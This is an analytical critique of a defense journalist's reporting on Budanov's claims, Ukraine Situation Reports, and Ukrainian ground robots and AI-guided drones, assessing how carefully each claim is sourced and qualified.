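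By October 28 NATO had confirmed that North Korean troops were in Kursk (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO chief confirms North Korean troop deployment to Russia’s Kursk region* (2024)), and Washington put the number sent to Russia at 10,000 (AFP's *North Korea sent 10,000 troops to train in Russia, US says* (2024)). The War Zone's *North Korea Sending Russia Thousand Of Workers To Build Shahed Drones* later described the site as the first to report the deployment. That is an overstatement, given Zelensky's statement and earlier stories in the Ukrainian press, but Altman may well have been the first to report the destination and the date.

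In June 2025 Budanov gave The War Zone another interview, which lasted an hour. He said that Russia had agreed to help North Korea build Shaheds, the Iranian-designed drones that fly into their targets and explode, and that Russian engineers had made North Korea's KN-23 missiles far more accurate. The War Zone's *Russia Giving North Korea Shahed-136 Attack Drone Production Capability* (2025) put several paragraphs of background before the questions and answers, a sensible compromise between a transcript and a reported story. The headline overstated the drone claim, since Budanov said only that the two countries had "just agreed to start" organizing production. He had already told Ukrinform much the same about the missiles in February.

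Budanov also expected North Korean laborers to come to Russia. Bermudez, Cha and Jun (2026), who studied satellite images of Russia's main Shahed factory for a Washington think tank, cite reports of up to 12,000 North Korean recruits for the factory. These reports fit his forecast, but they don't show whether drone production in North Korea has begun.

Altman was at his most careful with Budanov in a November 2025 story about Venezuela. Budanov told him that a Russian general, Oleg Makarevich, was leading more than 120 military advisers there, and shared two documents. The War Zone's *Russian General In Venezuela Leading Advisory Mission* said in its second paragraph that the claim was unverified, and later that the origin of one document was also unverified. Altman also asked the White House, the Pentagon and the US command for the region about the claim. Budanov thought the Russians would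 stay, behind the scenes, if the United States attacked. After the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, *Frontline report* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press, said that Moscow had withdrawn some of its personnel beforehand but refused to let Makarevich leave. If so, Budanov's prediction was only partly right.

### Publicity as part of the war

Budanov openly treats talking to journalists as part of his work. In the Reuters article *Ukraine's spymaster comes out of the shadows*, Balmforth wrote that Budanov used his public profile to get his message out and "to menace Russia from afar". Budanov told him that a spy chief can no longer do the job without a public profile. Some of Budanov's other statements are very strange. According to an article carried by Today in the Markets, he has claimed that Putin has cancer and that doubles appear in Putin's place on television,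 which Budanov's analysts supposedly detect from details such as ear lobes.

An interviewer who prints Budanov's claims at length risks becoming part of his campaign. In October 2022, Budanov told Altman that Putin was unlikely to survive the war and that Russians were actively discussing who would replace him. By February 2025, he was calling Putin's regime "absolutely stable".

The usual defense of such interviews is that a wartime intelligence chief's words are news in themselves, and that clear attribution lets everyone check them later. Dated forecasts can be checked this way, and without Altman's transcripts it would be much harder to show how wrong Budanov was about Crimea. The defense is weak when the source is keeping a secret. In 2023 Altman asked Budanov whether he had been in touch with Prigozhin before the mutiny, and Budanov dismissed the question as rumor. He has since told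 The New York Times that they were in regular contact until shortly before the mutiny, according to RazomUA's *Budanov and Prigozhin*. Readers of the 2023 interview could not have known that Budanov was withholding this when he assessed the mutiny for them.

The defense also depends on somebody doing the checking. Altman did it in June 2023, but his descriptions of the 2021 warning have grown more flattering. In March 2022 he called it "fairly accurate" but admitted that much of the mapped plan had not happened. In January 2026 he wrote simply that Budanov had laid out how and when Russia would invade. The warning was already impressive, and Altman also has an interest in its reputation.

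The failed forecasts are Budanov's errors, but Altman is responsible for quoting him correctly, making clear who is speaking and giving readers some means of judging the claims. There is no sign that Budanov has disputed a quotation, and Altman nearly always attributes the central claim. He is less consistent about finding a second source. He did so in 2021, on the fighter jets and on North Korea, but the 2022 and 2023 transcripts rely on Budanov alone.

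### From spy chief to chief of staff

On January 2, 2026, Zelensky made Budanov head of the president's office in place of Andrii Yermak, who had lost the job in a corruption scandal. Budanov, who had already joined Ukraine's delegation for peace negotiations, spoke briefly with Altman that day and said his goals were negotiations, coordination and "stabilization of the internal situation". He would keep his military rank but have no further role in the GUR's operations.

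In *Ukrainian Spy Master Kyrylo Budanov Explains His New Job*, Altman (2026) was more detached than in 2022. He wrote that the appointment gave Zelensky political cover, that Budanov had little experience of running a bureaucracy, and that the post would make it harder for him to run against Zelensky. Such a run was a real possibility, since a December poll had Budanov winning a runoff between them by 56% to 44%.

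The change makes Budanov a more difficult source. When he was an intelligence chief, he wanted weapons for Ukraine, and readers could take that into account. Now he also speaks for a president and may one day run for office, and his statements about the prospects for peace are part of a negotiation. In May 2026 he was still involved in the talks and said he believed in them, according to Kyiv Post's *Budanov Says Kremlin Still Trying to Kill Him*. He has also become more guarded. In January he answered "I'll see" when Altman asked which of Ukraine's internal problems concerned him most.

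## Reporting the war: daily reports, drones and automation

Altman spends far more time on quick news stories than on long interviews like those with Budanov. The War Zone lists 12 articles by him for the nine days from January 29 to February 6, 2024, and he kept the same pace that spring. At more than an article a day, he has little time to check what people tell him, so how he labels their claims matters a lot.

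### What he writes about

Counting his articles by subject gives a rough idea of his range. The War Zone lists five of his articles from April 2022, apparently his first for the site. The last row of the table combines The War Zone's list for late April 2024 with an overlapping one from The Drive.

| Period | Articles | Ukraine | Middle East | US forces and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 5–14, 2022 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
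| January 29–February 6, 2024 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| April 19–May 2, 2024 | 16 | 10 | 3 | 3 |

Slightly under half of the 33 articles are about Ukraine and a third are about the Middle East. The rest range from a new US light tank to a flamethrowing robot dog. The mix varies a lot from week to week. In early February 2024, when the United States was bombing Iranian-backed militias, Altman wrote about little else. The samples are small and none is later than May 2024, but they are consistent with his current biography, which names the Middle East and Ukraine as his main subjects.

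### How a Ukraine Situation Report is built

Altman handles the most claims at once in the Ukraine Situation Report. He wrote only one in each of the two 2024 periods, so it is not a daily report. Each edition opens with one long story. A section called "The Latest" then summarizes each part of the front, using the daily assessments of the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group that maps the fighting. Short items follow, most with a post from X, formerly Twitter, underneath.

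Altman's *Ukraine Situation Report* (2026) of August 21 led with a plan to make the BRDM-2, a four-wheeled Soviet scout vehicle, remotely controlled. The news came from Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency. Col. Vladyslav Voloshyn, who heads the innovation directorate of Ukraine's armed forces, told the agency that day that his staff were working on controlling the vehicle from up to 1,000 kilometers away. He also planned to fit it with a foreign diesel engine, more mine protection and a gun of at least 12.7 mm.

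Altman quoted this at length and added his own reasoning. He thought the vehicles would probably attack positions that soldiers cannot reach on foot or help hold thinly defended parts of the front, and that a vehicle of this size could easily carry a robust satellite link. He noted that Voloshyn had given few details about how the vehicles would operate and no date for their deployment, so he drew on an interview he had done in May with Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defense technology.

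The rest of the edition drew on CNN, the Financial Times, Ukrainian officials and social media. These are its main claims:

| Claim | Where it came from | How Altman qualified it |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine is converting BRDM-2s | Voloshyn, through Ukrinform | Noted the missing details |
| Combat robots need AI to be effective | Altman's interview with Hrytseniuk | Attributed it |
| North Korea sent Russia about 50 ballistic missiles | GUR, through Ukrainian media and the Institute for the Study of War | "Reportedly" |
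| North Korea sent 8,500 more troops | GUR's deputy head, through CNN | Attributed it |
| Ukraine wants to use Starlink for strikes up to 200 km inside Russia | Unnamed people, through the Financial Times | Could not confirm it, asked SpaceX |
| Ukraine hit a refinery in Perm and an air base | Zelensky | Could not verify it |
| A Shahed crashed while a Ukrainian jet chased it | Video on social media | Called the cause unclear |
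| Russia has a drone that waits for the sound of a vehicle | A post on X | None |
| Russia put mirrors on a van to confuse drones | A post on X | "Reportedly", and effect unknown |

Altman names or links a source for nearly everything, so a reader can trace almost any claim in a few minutes. He is less consistent about adding caveats. He treated the Financial Times story most carefully, and contacted SpaceX, which runs the Starlink satellite network, for clarification. But he presented the listening drone as fact based on a single post by an X account called Drone Wars, though he did warn readers about the mirrored van, which came from the same account. The listening drone is the more serious claim, because a microphone may not be able to tell an army truck from an ambulance.

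The BRDM-2 story also needed an independent source. Everyone Altman quotes about the vehicles works for Ukraine's war effort, and SpaceX is the only organization the article says he contacted for it. *Ukraine takes Soviet BRDM-2s from its stockpile* (Mukhina, 2026), published by Euromaidan Press the same day, describes the same conversion but adds little confirmation, since both stories probably come from the same interview.

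Some details do not hold up well:

- In the headline, Kyiv "Is Turning" old armor into robotic combat vehicles. In the text it is only "working to" do so, and nobody has chosen the engine.
- Altman wrote that the vehicles would join "tens of thousands" of ground robots on the battlefield. He linked to his May interview, which gives a production goal of 50,000 for the year, not a count of robots in use.
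- He wrote that Elon Musk had shut Starlink off during Ukrainian attacks on Crimea. This repeats an early version of the story. Walter Isaacson, the biographer who first told it, corrected himself in 2023: the service was never on around Crimea, and Musk had refused to activate it.

The 1,000-kilometer figure is harder to judge. UNITED24 Media's *From Soviet Relic to Battlefield Robot*, citing the trade site Defense Express, gives it as the upgraded vehicle's operational range, which normally means how far it can drive. Both claims may be right, because a satellite link works at almost any distance, but somebody may have confused control distance with driving range. Altman quoted Voloshyn directly, which was the safest choice.

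Converted Soviet armor did reach the fighting later that year, in a cruder form. In *Ukraine turns old BTR into rolling bomb*, Mukhina (2026) reported in November, citing a battalion commander, that Ukrainian troops had driven an old armored personnel carrier into Russian lines as a remote-controlled bomb.

### A decree and a borrowed translation

Altman's *Ukraine Situation Report* (2026) of August 25 led with a decree by Putin that allowed the state to take over important facilities if their owners did too little to protect them from Ukrainian drones or to repair them. In May, Russia had begun to let private companies buy anti-aircraft guns, radars and jamming equipment.

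Altman linked to the decree on the Kremlin's website and noted that it does not specify what protection a company must have. Drawing on The War Zone's earlier reporting, he added that Russia's own military is short of air defenses, so it is unclear what is left for companies to buy.

Altman's headline, "Russia To Seize Commercial Infrastructure Left Unprotected From Drones", overstates Putin's decree, though his first paragraph correctly uses "allow" and "temporarily". PBS's *Putin decree lets Russia take control of infrastructure* (2026) more carefully says that the state "can temporarily seize" such facilities. According to Meduza's *Here’s what we know about Putin’s decree empowering the Russian state* (2026), the key provisions are open to very broad interpretation, so nobody could yet know how often Moscow would use them.

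Another problem is a quotation that Altman attributed to the Russian news site RBC, in English, about the weapons that companies could buy. The wording is identical to that of The Moscow Times' *Russia Lets Private Firms Buy Heavy Weapons to Defend Sites* (2026), which had summarized RBC's story in May. RBC publishes in Russian, and two translators would be very unlikely to produce the same long sentences. Altman or an editor probably took the English from The Moscow Times, or from a site that had reprinted it, and credited only RBC. RBC deserved credit for the news, but Altman's article presented another newspaper's paraphrase as a direct quotation from RBC.

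Most of this edition relays reporting from other outlets, including Bloomberg, The Wall Street Journal and Reuters. It includes statements from more Russian sources than the edition four days earlier, among them the Kremlin's spokesman and a regional governor. It does not say that The War Zone asked anyone for comment or that the site could not verify a claim.

Reuters reported a claim by Ukraine's defense ministry that its automated system finds about 70% of enemy targets in drone video in real time. Altman repeated the claim without comment, but it needed a caveat. At that rate, the system misses about three in ten targets, and the figure doesn't show how often it marks something harmless as a target. Those false detections matter at least as much as the misses if weapons are to act on the results.

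### Who picks the target

Reports on "AI drones" and "robots" often mix up machines that work very differently. Three terms help to separate them:

- **Remote control** means that a person steers the machine and fires its weapons over a radio, cable or satellite link. The BRDM-2, as Voloshyn described it, is an example.
- **Terminal guidance** is onboard software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight, usually to a target that a person has chosen. Russia's Tyuvik attack drone works this way. Its operator picks the target, and the drone can then reach it even if jamming cuts the link.
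- **An autonomous weapon** selects and attacks a target without a person choosing it. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones of this kind a day in May 2025, in groups of two to six. They find, classify and select targets, and no operator has to approve the strike.

The last two examples come from the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The listening drone in Altman's August 21 report would also be an autonomous weapon if it exists and works as described, though it is more like a land mine than a thinking machine.

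A loitering munition can fall under any or none of these headings. The basic Shahed flies to coordinates entered before launch, so nobody steers it and it does not select its own target.

### From tanks to ground robots

None of Altman's five articles from April 2022 mentions drones in its title. One reported that Ukraine was "in critical need of more tanks". In his August 25, 2026 report, he relayed a New York Times story that the surviving donated tanks mostly sit hidden in forests because cheap drones destroy them so easily. He didn't connect this with the BRDM-2 story from four days earlier, though it raises the question of how long a lightly armored scout vehicle would last where tanks cannot. Losing the vehicle is easier to accept because it has no crew, but it is still as easy to hit.

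In between, drones took up more and more of his work. Four of the 16 titles from late April and early May 2024 mention them. *Ukraine Appears To Be Using Light Planes Converted Into Reusable Bomber Drones* covers aircraft that, unlike the Shahed, drop their weapons and fly home. He returned to the Shahed in June 2025, when Budanov told him about plans to build it in North Korea. By 2026 he was also asking how much drones do on their own.

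### A turret that opens fire

Altman's hour-long conversation with Hrytseniuk appeared on May 27 as *Inside The Effort To Build Ukraine’s Ground Robot Arsenal* (Altman, 2026). Hrytseniuk said that 280 Ukrainian companies were making 550 models of ground robot. Most carry supplies through the last 10 to 15 kilometers before the front, where drones make it very dangerous for soldiers to move. Others collect the wounded, and more than ten models carry machine guns or grenade launchers. Robots carried out more than 10,000 supply missions in April. In August, they carried out more than 25,000 missions of all kinds, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Both figures come from the Ukrainian side.

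When Altman asked how the robots use AI against drones, Hrytseniuk said the AI recognizes and tracks objects and gives the operator recommendations. Altman then asked whether the systems find the target, work out its distance, altitude and speed, and open fire on their own. Hrytseniuk answered "Yes" but declined to share technical details.

This is the most important answer in the interview, but it is not clear what it covers. Altman had combined several questions, and the "yes" conflicts with the previous answer, in which the operator only gets advice. Altman then moved on to fiber-optic cables, where he did press Hrytseniuk. Hrytseniuk first said that ground robots do not use them, but when Altman asked "Not at all?" he admitted that a few do. It would have been more valuable to press him in the same way on who decides to fire.

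But another Brave1 official, Ihor Shmyryov, who runs its ground robot department, said that the operator is still central to how the machines work, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*. Both men could be right if the turrets fire by themselves only at drones, which may arrive too fast for a person to react. Ships have had guns that can fire by themselves for decades. One is the Phalanx, which can find and engage incoming missiles automatically. Altman wrote about it in January 2024, when one shot down a Houthi missile. But Hrytseniuk also said that Ukraine uses its combat robots against Russian soldiers and small Russian planes, and the interview does not establish whether a person must approve those shots.

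In the August report on the BRDM-2, Altman reused Hrytseniuk's line about recommendations but left out the "yes". Readers who saw only the later article would conclude that a person always decides. The omission also made it easier to miss that Voloshyn had not mentioned AI in the remarks Altman quoted. The article doesn't show that the converted BRDM-2 will be anything more than remote-controlled.

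### Hunting trucks with AI

On June 9, two weeks after the Brave1 interview, Altman (2026) was much more precise in *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. He questioned an unnamed drone officer of the First Corps Azov, a unit of Ukraine's National Guard. The unit had modified the engines and communications of cheap fixed-wing drones, including the American-made Hornet, which extended their range from about 50 kilometers to as much as 250. The campaign targeted supplies far from the front because they move there in tanker trucks and trains, which carry far more than soldiers can on their backs near the front, and because Russia cannot guard every road.

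The officer said that AI steers the drones in the last part of the flight and can also recognize a type of target and attack it without the operator. Altman asked whether there was a "man in the loop", who must approve each strike, or a "man on the loop", who watches and can intervene. The officer first answered that a person "usually" makes the final decision, then said that unit policy leaves it "exclusively" to the operator. When Altman asked again, the officer said that people could technically be out of the loop, but that his unit keeps them in.

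The same Hornet can be an autonomous weapon or a drone with terminal guidance, depending on how its unit uses it. The difference is only one of policy, which a unit can change overnight or ignore when the radio link fails. Altman got this distinction on the record with two short questions. He did not ask about the exceptions that separate "usually" from "exclusively".

The Institute for the Study of War's paper from a year earlier found that neither side was using AI drones at scale, and that drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets without human help. One Russian Lancet had locked onto an armored vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. But the paper also included evidence that supports the officer's account. A Ukrainian manufacturer said that terminal guidance already worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances, but was still difficult on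 small quadcopters. Azov used fixed-wing drones, and the officer said they first saw combat in January or February 2026, well after the paper appeared.

Other reporting confirms that the campaign was real and large. Analysts had used images and video to locate about 150 strikes on Russian vehicles since early May, according to NDTV's *Ukraine's drone campaign targets Russian supply routes, not just front-line forces*. This evidence doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the targets. In Altman's article, the only source for the claim that the drones can pick their own targets is an anonymous officer who had good reason to make them sound formidable.

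AI also helped plan the strikes. Army Recognition's *Ukraine's new AI-powered drone campaign across Crimea could collapse Russia's Southern Front* describes software from the American company Palantir that finds gaps in Russian air defenses and routes the drones through them. Altman's interview covers only the software on the drones, and the officer would not discuss how intelligence guides them.

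Altman's introduction is less careful than his questions. He stated as fact that Azov had created the campaign, though the interview's only source for this is Azov's officer. In the Brave1 article, he wrote without citing anyone that even the most advanced militaries cannot come close to Ukraine's pace with ground robots. These are judgments about Ukraine's skill. He gives no opinion in any of the four 2026 articles on AI itself or on whether machines should be allowed to choose whom they attack, and his choice of subjects is not evidence of one.

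None of the four has a correction notice either, though the Azov interview needs one. In the transcript, the Ukrainian officer calls the Hornet and the Darts "simple fixed-wing chemical drones", which makes it appear that his unit flies chemical weapons. He almost certainly said "kamikaze", the word he had used one answer earlier.
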